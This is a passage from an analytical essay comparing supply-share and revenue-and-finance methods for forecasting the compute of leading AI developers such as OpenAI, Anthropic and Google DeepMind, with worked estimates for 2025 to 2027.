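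Dean's 9% belongs with the first row because he counts chips made. It describes nearly the same fleet as Epoch AI's higher figure of 10% to 15%, which is for running chips. Applying a 15% share to a forecast of chips sold would inflate the leader's compute by 70%.

The growth of the share is harder to measure than its level. OpenAI's 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024, estimated from its electrical capacity, were 5.8% of the stock. A rise from 5.8% to 8.7% is growth of 1.5x, the yearly rate that Dean assumes. The estimates from OpenAI's cloud spending rise only from 7.6% to 8.2%, or about 1.08x. The data are therefore consistent with both Dean's rate and almost no growth.

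### The five largest developers

The estimates below for the end of 2025 are Epoch AI's medians. The figures for 2024 come from its documentation.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
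| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The interval for SpaceXAI is narrow because the company has published how many chips are in its data centres. The main doubt is whether a second group of 110,000 chips was partly running by December.

Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's compute by starting from Google's total. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 69% were running. Its finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud. That half includes chips rented to outsiders and most business use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of Google's running compute, with a range of 32% to 67%.

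Some evidence supports a large allocation. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line made up mostly of shared AI research, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion in research and development costs. Google's chips are also cheaper to run. But Google also needs AI chips for advertising, search, maps and translation. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks that training and research at DeepMind alone took about 40% of Google's compute. That estimate is hard to reconcile with half going to the cloud business, because only about 10% would remain for everything else.

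Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running. Its frontier laboratory also has to compete for chips, in this case with the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, then changed course and promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI estimates the laboratory's share at 33% to 81%. Better chip counts would not narrow either interval much, because most of the uncertainty is about how the two companies divide their chips.

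These intervals matter for scoring any forecast of "the leader". If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, there is about a 40% chance that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI. Under the same assumptions, the median estimate for the largest of the five fleets, whichever developer had it, is about 1.9 million H100e, compared with 1.74 million for OpenAI. That would be 9.5% of the chips sold, still close to Dean's 9%.

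Dean's forecast for the five combined was also close. He has their share rising from 21% at the end of 2024 to 65% at the end of 2027, or about 1.46x a year. By Epoch AI's medians, it rose from 22% to 31% in the first year, or 1.4x. His starting estimate was weakest for Anthropic. He gave it 360,000 H100e at the end of 2024, above Epoch AI's interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

### Revenue in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $30 billion at the start of 2026, according to You and Bye. By August 2026 it was $105 billion. The run rate grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualized 7.5 in the first months of 2026. Combining the two companies removes the effect of one taking customers from the other, but not the effect of their different accounting.

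Later reports support the August figure. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion at Anthropic and $10 billion at OpenAI, which is a combined annual rate of $108 billion for the middle of the quarter.

Another leak was much less accurate. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, citing people familiar with its finances. EconoTimes put the run rate at that time at about $50 billion. The quarterly figures are more consistent with the lower number. A run rate of $40 billion in mid-August, growing 50% a quarter, would reach about $49 billion by the end of September, while reaching $70 billion would have required 75% growth in six weeks. The sources may have used a different definition of recurring revenue, but a forecaster who used $70 billion as R in the budget equation would still have overstated OpenAI's revenue by about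 $20 billion a year.

Neither method would have predicted the surge from what was known in December 2025. Extrapolating 2025's growth of 4.7x gives a combined run rate of about $78 billion in August, a quarter below the actual figure. The supply-share method has no revenue term. Chip production for 2026 depended on orders and factories already in place, and the large cloud companies were raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, the same rate as before.

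A forecaster who updated the revenue-and-finance method every quarter would have noticed the change first, because Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled between January and March, well before a chip count could have shown any change. But using revenue alone would then have led to a large overestimate of compute spending. Over 2025 as a whole, Anthropic spent about $1.50 on compute per dollar of sales. At that ratio, third-quarter revenue of $17 billion implies a compute bill of $25 billion, but the actual bill was $9.8 billion.

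Compute spending lagged revenue because developers order capacity long before they use it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic links the rise to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could serve. To grow faster, it had to take over chips that someone else was already using, as it did with SpaceX's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month.

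The supply-share method would therefore have missed the acceleration in sales, but its forecast of compute in 2026 would not have been far off. The revenue method would have signaled the higher spending early, though most of that spending could only add chips later.

### A forecast tied to OpenAI

Anthropic supplied about three quarters of the two companies' combined growth between January and August 2026. At the end of March its run rate was $30 billion, and OpenAI's was about $25 billion. Different accounting rules may explain all of that lead. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's run rate would have been $8 billion lower under OpenAI's rules, or $22 billion, which would have put OpenAI ahead. However, OpenAI had reason to make a rival look small. If Anthropic's second-quarter revenue is reduced by the same proportion, it is still $8.5 billion, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion, so by then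 Anthropic was ahead under either set of rules.

Dean extrapolated OpenAI's past revenue to forecast $45 billion for 2026. That is almost 30% too high for OpenAI but too low for Anthropic, whose revenue for the year would reach about $50 billion if its fourth quarter only matched its third. A forecaster has to say in advance whether a revenue figure is for OpenAI, the company with the most revenue or the company with the most compute.

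In 2026 the developer with the highest revenue and the one that spent the most on compute were probably different companies. Anthropic spent about $19 billion on compute in the first nine months and would reach about $29 billion for the year at the third quarter's pace, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion. OpenAI could spend more despite lower sales because investors covered the shortfall. Its third-quarter operating loss was larger than its revenue, while Anthropic's operating loss was only $567 million, according to PYMNTS. A forecaster who had switched from OpenAI's accounts to Anthropic's in the spring would have improved the revenue forecast but underestimated compute.

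The lead in compute may not last either. Epoch AI reported in May that some outside analysts expected each company to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October or November and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections.

### How the forecasters graded themselves

AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, has assessed its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) rates how fast events moved for each prediction, and puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at a run rate of about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation was behind, reaching $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.

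Compute mostly grew at the forecast pace. The possible exception was the size of the largest training run, because the graders doubted that any company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were very unsure, since developers no longer publish the size of their runs.

The headline figure of 65% understates how well AI 2027 did on compute. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute, and the graders averaged by category so that these would not dominate, because they are more uncertain about what AI systems can do with a given amount of compute than about the amount itself. Averaging by category makes sense for judging AI progress, but a plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%.

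The category scores can also mislead. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that an 80% score, which a reader had taken to be for revenue, averaged revenue and valuation. Revenue by itself was ahead of the prediction and had moved further ahead since the grading.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. By then it had removed the compute predictions for late 2025 and some benchmark predictions for mid-2025 because they were old. It also did not grade the compute budget of DeepCent, the scenario's largest Chinese developer, because it lacked data. Removing old predictions is reasonable, but it makes the February and August scores hard to compare. One of the removed benchmark predictions had gone badly, so some of the improvement may come from dropping it. The August score also includes less evidence about compute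 than the February one.

The graders still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. Unlike Dean's figure, this estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling reached the millions of chips needed to change the estimate much.

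The August update now also uses revenue as one of three ways to estimate when AI systems will be able to replace human programmers at the leading company. The forecasters assume that revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capabilities, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. They expected growth to slow and chose a current rate of 5x to 7x a year. Anthropic's third-quarter growth of 47% works out to 4.7x a year, already a little below that range.

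### How hard the test was

When Dean wrote, the large cloud companies had already announced spending plans that indicated much of what would happen in 2025. His successful forecasts for that year are also not independent of each other, because the leader's compute is the world stock multiplied by the leader's share. His figures for 2026 and 2027 depend much more on his own assumptions, and nobody has yet measured compute for those years.

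AI 2027's accurate revenue forecast was its more impressive result. According to the AI Futures Project, participants in a survey of forecasts for 2025 predicted about half of the total revenue that leading AI companies went on to earn. One forecaster who registered predictions in December 2024 wrote in Planned Obsolescence that they had been "much too bearish about AI revenue". A compute budget based on typical revenue forecasts from that time would have been too low for 2025, unless the forecaster had also expected investors to make up the difference. AI 2027's accuracy on revenue is therefore weak evidence of how accurate future forecasters' revenue inputs will be.

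## Where the two methods disagree, and why

The two equations always agree for a past date, so when two forecasts differ, at least one forecaster has left something out. The table lists the usual causes and how each distorts the simple form of a method.

| Cause | Method that goes wrong | Its compute forecast is |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developers run out of other users' chips to take over | Revenue and finance | Too high |
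| Compute gets more expensive | Revenue and finance | Too high |
| Revenue grows faster than expected | Supply and share | Too low |
| A parent company pays for the chips | Revenue and finance | Too low |
| A developer keeps its best models for its own research | Revenue and finance | Too low |

### The limit on share

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. As long as other users hold most of the chips, the two can grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI uses a simple illustration to show how long this could last. If the two start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world's compute triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

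The same reasoning gives the time to any ceiling. After t years, the developers' compute has grown by a factor of g_developer^t and the world's by g_world^t. A starting share of s_0 has therefore become s_0 × (g_developer / g_world)^t. Setting this equal to the ceiling, s_max, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(s_max / s_0) / ln(g_developer / g_world).

In the illustration, the two developers reach 80% after ln(80/20) / ln(4/3) = 1.39 / 0.29 = 4.8 years. That time depends mostly on the gap between the growth rates. The table varies only the world's growth rate, with the developers starting at 20% and growing 4x a year.

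| World growth per year | Yearly growth in the developers' share | Years to 40% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5x | 1.14x | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| 3x | 1.33x | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 2x | 2x | 1.0 | 2.0 |

When developers' compute grows only slightly faster than the world's, small errors in measured growth can greatly change the forecast. If the world's compute tripled each year and both developers' compute grew 4.5x, the higher estimate of OpenAI's growth in 2025, their combined share would reach 80% in 3.4 years. At the lower estimate of 3.2x, it would take more than 21 years.

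Errors in the other inputs change the forecast less. If the developer's compute grows 4x a year and the world's grows 3x, starting from a 15% share instead of 20% delays reaching the ceiling by exactly one year, and lowering the ceiling from 80% to 60% brings it one year closer. Nobody knows where the ceiling is. The rest of the world's compute runs recommender systems, open models, image and video generators, and research in fields such as biology and robotics, and many of its users hold long cloud contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic can buy out some of these users, but Epoch AI warns that this may be very difficult and expensive. They also compete with others for the same chips. At the same growth rates, the combined share of the five largest developers would rise from 38% to 80% in 2.6 years.

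More recent data suggest that world growth is below 3x. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. The total stock takes a few years to start growing at the same rate as sales. If sales were about 13 million H100e in 2025 and keep growing 2.5x a year, the world stock rises from 20 million to 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million at the end of 2027. Two developers that together start with 20% of the world stock and quadruple their compute every year would then reach 80% in a little over three years, early in 2029.

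The revenue-and-finance method has no such ceiling. In the high case for Anthropic above, the budget of $274 billion a year in the third quarter of 2027 would pay for 27 million H100e at the company's end-of-2025 price of about $1.15 an hour. The world stock would be about 108 million by then, so Anthropic would need a quarter of it, up from 6% less than two years earlier. Its share might rise by part of that amount, but OpenAI, Google and Meta would be trying to increase their shares too.

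The supply-share method avoids this mistake only if the forecaster stops raising the share in time. At Dean's growth rate of 1.5x a year, the leader's share would take 3.4 years to rise from 20% at the end of 2027 to 80%.

### Growth after the headroom runs out

Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total. For it to keep quadrupling every year, the world's chip production would have to quadruple every year too. Chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so capital spending would have to grow about 3.1x a year (4 / 1.3).

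Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and grew 3.1x a year, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029. The 2029 figure is roughly 8% of today's world output, close to the 10% maximum in Davidson's model. A third year of this growth would bring spending to about a quarter of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

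The companies that build most of the data centers are already near the limit of what they can pay for from their own earnings. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would need money from lenders or shareholders to increase spending further. Their spending has been growing about 70% a year. Combined with better chips, that rate would eventually make the world's compute grow about 2.2x a year.

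Compute would keep growing even if spending slowed. If spending stayed flat after 2027 and chips kept improving by 30% a year, the stock of 137 million H100e would still grow 1.8x in 2028, 1.6x in 2029 and 1.5x in 2030, ignoring retired chips. That is much slower than the 4x a year a developer may be used to. Nesov argues that funding for the largest training systems could run out, which would also cause a slowdown at about that time.

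### Rising prices

When demand for chips exceeds supply, prices rise, and a forecaster who divides a budget by last year's price will overestimate compute. Chip rents rose roughly 30% in early 2026, so the same budget could rent about 23% fewer chips.

The error is larger for a forecaster who expected the usual fall in price. OpenAI paid $1.60 per H100e-hour at the end of 2025. A forecaster who expected this to fall to $1.23 within a year would predict that $10 billion of new yearly spending buys 930,000 H100e. At $2.08, 30% above the starting price, it buys only 550,000, or 41% fewer.

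How much prices rose depends on the chip and the contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, almost 40% more. The data company Silicon Data, cited in UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, reports that the H100's price rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August, while the newer B200's rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the trading platform Ornn showing later increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200.

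Prices for short rentals also swing too much from week to week to use as the effective price in a forecast. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that Ornn's H100 price rose 22% in a month to $3.28.

Large developers are partly protected from price increases because they mostly sign contracts for four or five years. If a quarter of a developer's chips are on new contracts at a 30% higher price, its average price rises only 7.5%. Anthropic had less protection because about half of its third-quarter bill was on short-term contracts.

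SemiAnalysis expects rents to keep rising because, by its estimate, AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so customers could pay much more before they cut back. The firm sells price data and helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it benefits from a tight market. However, later figures from Silicon Data and Ornn moved in the direction it predicted.

The price of chips also makes the two methods agree eventually. When the number of chips is fixed and everyone's budget grows by 30%, the price rises by 30% and nobody gets any more compute. A developer gains chips only if its budget grows faster than other buyers' budgets. In a shortage, therefore, its share of all spending on compute is a better guide to the size of its fleet than its own budget.

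### Revenue surprises

The supply-share method underestimates a developer's compute when its sales grow much faster than the forecaster expected in choosing the share. After Anthropic's sales surged in early 2026, it signed large expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier in April, then took over Colossus 1 in May.

Colossus 1 alone equaled 24% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, so one contract gave Anthropic about half the growth in share that Dean assumes for a whole year, without anyone making more chips. Anthropic probably paid a high price to get the compute quickly. Its rent of $15 billion a year would be about $6 per H100e-hour if it covered only Colossus 1, but it also covers part of Colossus 2, so the actual rate is lower.

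Most of the new capacity takes longer to arrive. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic will get about 3.5 GW of Google's chips from 2027. If those chips were as efficient as Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, they would provide about 3 million H100e, two and a half times what Anthropic had then. A share chosen before the surge would therefore be slightly too low for 2026 and much too low for later years.

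Disappointing sales slow a developer's compute growth less than strong sales speed it up. A developer whose revenue falls short still has to pay for the chips it has ordered. It may stop signing new contracts, but its compute will keep growing for a while as data centres open. A forecaster who lowers the budget in step with revenue would forecast too little compute.

### Developers inside larger companies

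Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory don't have to earn enough to pay for their chips, so a forecast based only on their AI revenue would be far too low. At just under $1 per H100e-hour, the 1.58 million H100e that DeepMind used at the end of 2025 would cost Google a little less than $14 billion a year. Outsiders can estimate that budget only by estimating the number of chips first.

The parent company can also change the laboratory's compute without spending anything. If Google raised DeepMind's share of its running chips from about 46% to the 90% that Dean expects in 2027, DeepMind's compute would almost double, to 3.1 million H100e, with no new chips.

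New chips give Google even more freedom to decide how much compute DeepMind gets. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. That quarter's shipments were larger than DeepMind's whole fleet nine months earlier. Some of these chips go to Anthropic and other outside customers, and Gemini's revenue would not help a forecaster guess how many DeepMind gets.

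Parent companies give up revenue when they move chips from other uses to their AI laboratories. Meta credited recommendations with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. Epoch AI thinks such systems could easily have added tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta's revenue. This revenue makes a sudden shift of chips to the laboratories less likely, though it also helps pay for their work.

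The supply-share method works better for these developers because a forecaster can start from the parent company's chips, although the laboratory's part of them is still a guess. Meta's compute is more complicated to forecast because, since late 2025, the company has rented chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave as well as using its own.

### Keeping the best models for research

Revenue can also stop being a guide to compute at an independent developer if the company shifts chips from serving customers to its own research. This happens in the last year of the AI 2027 scenario. The figures in the table are the percentages in Dean's usage table multiplied by the leader's average compute. Internal work covers experiments, synthetic data and AI systems that do research, while training runs and monitoring account for the rest.

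| | 2024 | Q1 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute, H100e | 0.25 million | 7 million | 12 million | 15 million |
| Share that serves customers | 33% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Compute that serves customers | 0.08 million | 1.4 million | 2.2 million | 2.0 million |
| Share for internal work | 25% | 47% | 57% | 63% |
| Compute for internal work | 0.06 million | 3.3 million | 6.8 million | 9.5 million |

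In the last three months of 2027, the fleet grows by a quarter, but the compute that serves customers falls by about a tenth. Dean gives two reasons. The company delays releasing its best models because they are so useful to its own researchers, and experiments become the bottleneck once AI systems do most of the other research work. Experiments' share of the fleet rises from 14% to 35% within the year.

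Projecting compute from revenue would give too low a figure for the last quarter of 2027. Dean's forecast of $140 billion in revenue for the year, divided among the quarters in proportion to the compute that serves customers, gives about $38 billion for that quarter. The usage table has a compute bill of $45 billion for the same period. The company would have to cover the difference of about $7 billion, plus all its salaries and other costs, from savings or investors. A company can do this for a few quarters, but to do it for years it would need investors or a government willing to pay for research whose products it isn't selling.

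The developer also gives up sales. On Dean's figures, each H100e serving customers in 2027 earns about $78,000 a year. Serving customers with 20% of the last quarter's fleet instead of 13% would take another million H100e and could earn roughly $80 billion more a year, if buyers wanted that much more at the same price. There were certainly buyers in 2026. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), said that AI companies could earn more if they had more compute. OpenAI had scaled back its video tool, Sora, to free chips for its core services.

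So far there is little sign of such a separation. Dean expected 30% of the leader's compute to serve customers in 2025, while OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference that year. But Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' own use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. That growth may have begun from a tiny base, so a forecaster can't infer from it how much of the fleet the researchers use.

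### Does supply follow demand?

The supply-share method assumes that factories determine the world stock of AI chips. But factories make these chips to fill orders, many of which are placed to meet the leading developers' demand. If higher revenue at OpenAI or Anthropic leads to more chips for everyone, a forecaster can't project the stock first and the developers' share afterwards.

This objection has some historical support. After ChatGPT's release, Nvidia's AI sales grew more than fourfold in 2023. Advanced packaging then became the bottleneck, but according to Epoch AI it eased during 2025 because TSMC had added capacity.

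Chip companies are now spending heavily to repeat this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months of 2026, and that Nvidia may pay suppliers in advance so they can expand faster. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reports that the supplier Kinsus plans to expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia's chip substrates (the boards that connect a chip to its server) to more than 3.5 times its current level.

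Some of this expansion is earmarked for the leading developers. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The two developers had about 3.3 GW at the end of 2025. The partners have closed $35 billion in financing for the first gigawatt, and at that price 20 GW would cost $700 billion.

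The usual reply is that supply responds slowly. How slowly depends on the component. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor manufacturing. So AI chips can still displace other products on processor lines, as Dean expected, but making more packaging and memory requires new lines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* finds that packaging, memory and processor manufacturing have all been in tight supply since 2023, although the industry has had three years to catch up.

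Lithography machines and electrical power take longer still. Juijn and colleagues argue that the supply chain already runs close to its maximum, so building more data centres in Europe would change where chips go but not how many there are. This is an assumption in their scenario, not a measurement, but it describes well what happens in the short run when one developer orders more chips.

Nvidia's forecasts for its next fiscal year, which runs to January 2028, are a test of the reply. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in August the company expected revenue to grow 70%. Demand was growing at about 100%, but Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that supply allowed only 70%. Over the next three months Nvidia added $111 billion to its supply commitments. In November it raised the forecast to 75%, citing stronger demand and more manufacturing capacity.

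That increase is small, because annual growth of 75% instead of 70% means only 3% more revenue. Nvidia also plans new prices for that year, so a 3% rise in its average price could explain the whole change. Nvidia has an interest in telling investors that customers want more than it can make, but rental prices support the claim. Even six-year-old A100 chips cost more to rent than they did in January. If supply had kept up with demand, rents for old chips should have fallen as new ones arrived.

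In the memory shortage, for example, demand raised prices more than output. Memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of memory to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres, so strong demand for AI left those companies with fewer chips running. Nvidia says its latest commitments are mainly for memory over several years, so part of the $390 billion pays for higher prices instead of additional chips.

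Custom chips are a weaker counterexample than they appear. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue rose 221% in a year. The total computing power of its TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter, but the number of TPUs rose only about 65%, and the rest of the gain came from more powerful TPU models. TPUs also use the same kinds of packaging and memory as Nvidia's chips, so some of Broadcom's growth probably took supply from other chip designers.

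No single developer is large enough to change the total supply of chips by much. Nvidia expects AI laboratories to account for about a quarter of its business next year. If all of them wanted 40% more chips than expected, and Nvidia could fill every order, its output would rise by about 10%. The extra demand would still mostly change who gets the chips.

For a forecast one year ahead, it is reasonable to treat the world stock as nearly independent of developers' revenue. The objection is much stronger at three years, because suppliers have time to build packaging and memory lines. If strong sales raised the growth of the world stock from 2.5x to 2.75x a year, the stock would be 10% larger after one year but 33% larger after three. A supply forecast made before a boom in revenue will therefore be too low for later years, until a shortage of lithography machines or power limits growth regardless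 of how much developers order.

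## Reconciling the two in one forecast

The supply-share method limits the forecast by chip supply but not by money, and the revenue-and-finance method does the reverse. A forecaster who runs both can adjust the inputs until one fleet satisfies both limits. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Fix the date, the unit and what counts as the developer's compute.
2. Estimate that compute by both methods.
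3. Restate each result in the other method's terms. Dividing the chips that the budget buys by the world stock gives an implied share. Pricing the chips in the assumed share gives an implied budget.
4. Add up the compute of all the large developers and see how many running chips remain for everyone else.
5. If the total exceeds the supply, or leaves other users implausibly little, raise the price or lower the developers' growth until it fits.
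6. If the budget can't pay for the assumed share, name who will pay the difference. If nobody plausibly will, lower the share.
7. Repeat the calculation with ranges, letting inputs that tend to move together do so.

In a forecast for two or three years ahead, another remedy at step 5 is to assume a larger world stock. A forecaster who does this should be able to say who is building the extra factories and data centres.

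### OpenAI at the end of 2026

The forecast is for the compute available to OpenAI on 31 December 2026, in H100e, excluding the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models.

OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. If spending grew smoothly, its annual rate at the end of 2026 would be 1.66 times the year's total, or $83 billion. At $1.30 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 7.3 million H100e. There are two simpler forecasts. Another year of fourfold growth from 1.74 million gives 7.0 million, and Dean's 14% of 40 million gives 5.6 million.

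Newer figures suggest that $83 billion is too high. That estimate assumes the compute bill grows smoothly at 32% a quarter, but OpenAI's total costs rose only about 24% between the second and third quarters of 2026, from roughly $17 billion to $21 billion. If the compute bill also grew 24% a quarter, the same $50 billion of spending over the year would imply an annual rate of about $74 billion at year-end. This correction is rough because total costs also include salaries and stock pay.

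| Spending rate, end of 2026 | At $1.00 | At $1.30 | At $1.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83bn (smooth growth) | 9.5 million | 7.3 million | 5.6 million |
| $74bn (growth of 24% a quarter) | 8.4 million | 6.5 million | 5.0 million |

The price makes more difference than the spending rate. OpenAI was paying about $1.60 per H100e per hour at the end of 2025, and most of its contracts run for several years, so the chips it already had probably still cost that much. Those chips account for $24.4 billion of the $74 billion. Epoch AI assumes a price of $1.20 to $1.50 for the long contracts that Meta signed in late 2025. If OpenAI got its new chips for $1.30, the remaining $49.6 billion would rent 4.4 million H100e, for a total of 6.1 million at an average price just under $1.40. If it signed after rents had risen 30%, the total would be only 5.1 million.

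The supply-share method starts with a world stock of about 53 million H100e, assuming chip sales grew 2.5x in 2026. OpenAI's share was 8.7% a year earlier, and measurements of the share's growth range from 1.08x to 1.5x a year. That puts the share between 9.4% and 13%, and OpenAI's compute between 5.0 and 6.9 million H100e.

Electrical power gives a third estimate. Outside analysts expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. If everything added since 2025 is as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, that capacity can run 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. The analysts made their forecasts by May, before OpenAI's sales fell short of its plans.

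All three ranges include 6 million. At 6.1 million H100e, OpenAI's share of the world stock would be 11.5%, 1.3x its share a year earlier. Applying Dean's 14% share to the larger stock gives 7.4 million H100e, which would cost about $89 billion a year, $15 billion more than the estimated budget.

That $15 billion would have to come from outside finance, on top of a large existing subsidy. In November, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year and its non-compute costs at perhaps $28 billion. A compute budget of $74 billion would therefore need about $52 billion a year of outside finance, or somewhat less if OpenAI pays part of its other costs in stock. A 14% share would raise that to $67 billion. Investors might provide that much, but a forecaster who uses 14% should say that the forecast assumes they will.

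Fourfold growth passes the same test only if spending reached $83 billion a year. At that rate, with the old chips at $1.60 and the new ones at $1.30, OpenAI has 6.9 million H100e. The gap between 7.0 and 6.1 million therefore comes almost entirely from different estimates of how fast OpenAI was spending in December.

### Adding up the users

A forecast for one developer also has to leave enough chips for the others. The table counts running chips, allowing one quarter between sale and installation. The developers' figures for 2026 are assumptions, except for OpenAI's 6.1 million.

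| Millions of H100e | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Assumption for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 6.1 | Estimate from spending |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 3.6 | Triples |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 4.2 | Grows as fast as the world stock |
| Meta's frontier laboratory | 1.0 | 2.6 | Grows as fast as the world stock |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 1.0 | Expands Colossus 2 but rents part of it out |
| Everyone else | 9.9 | 23.9 | Whatever remains |
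| **All running chips** | **16** | **41.4** | Sales grow 2.5x |

Anthropic's figure is the least certain. At the prices assumed earlier for its long-term and short-term contracts, its third-quarter bill would pay for about 2.1 million H100e, but the 5 to 6 GW that analysts expected would power more than 4 million. Using either figure would change the amount left for everyone else by less than 2 million H100e.

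The forecast for 2026 fits within the chip supply, because everyone else still gets 2.4 times as many chips as a year earlier. Yet chip rents rose sharply that year, so counting chips can rule out an impossible forecast but doesn't show whether chips will be expensive.

### Inputs that move together

If the forecaster is 90% sure of the budget to within a factor of 1.3 and of the price to within a factor of 1.35, the range for compute depends on whether the two errors are related. Let b and c be the logarithms of those factors and r the correlation between the errors. The logarithm of the factor for compute is then

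√(b² + c² − 2rbc).

If the errors are independent, the factor is 1.49 and OpenAI's range is 4.1 to 9.1 million H100e. But the errors are probably positively correlated, because if chips are more expensive than expected, a given fleet also costs more. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor falls to 1.33 and the range narrows to 4.6 to 8.1 million.

When a forecaster adds two inputs rather than dividing one by the other, a positive correlation between their errors widens the range. Investors supply more money when sales are strong, so estimates of revenue and outside finance tend to be too high or too low together. If the revenue estimate could be off by $10 billion and the finance estimate by $15 billion, the total budget could be off by about $18 billion if the errors are independent and by $25 billion if they always move together.

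Epoch AI handles this by sampling related inputs jointly. It gives Anthropic's reported cloud bills for 2024 and 2025 a correlation of 0.5, presumably because too broad a definition of "compute" would inflate both. It uses the same correlation for DeepMind's shares of Google's cloud and internal chips. It samples the numbers of Google's Nvidia chips and TPUs independently, which it calls a simplification. An error in Google's total would shift both numbers in the same direction, but if Google bought more of one kind, it may have needed less of the other.

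In a forecast for several developers, some random draws will give every developer a large fleet at once. The forecaster should also rescale or discard any draw in which all users together have more chips than exist, which lowers the top of every developer's range.

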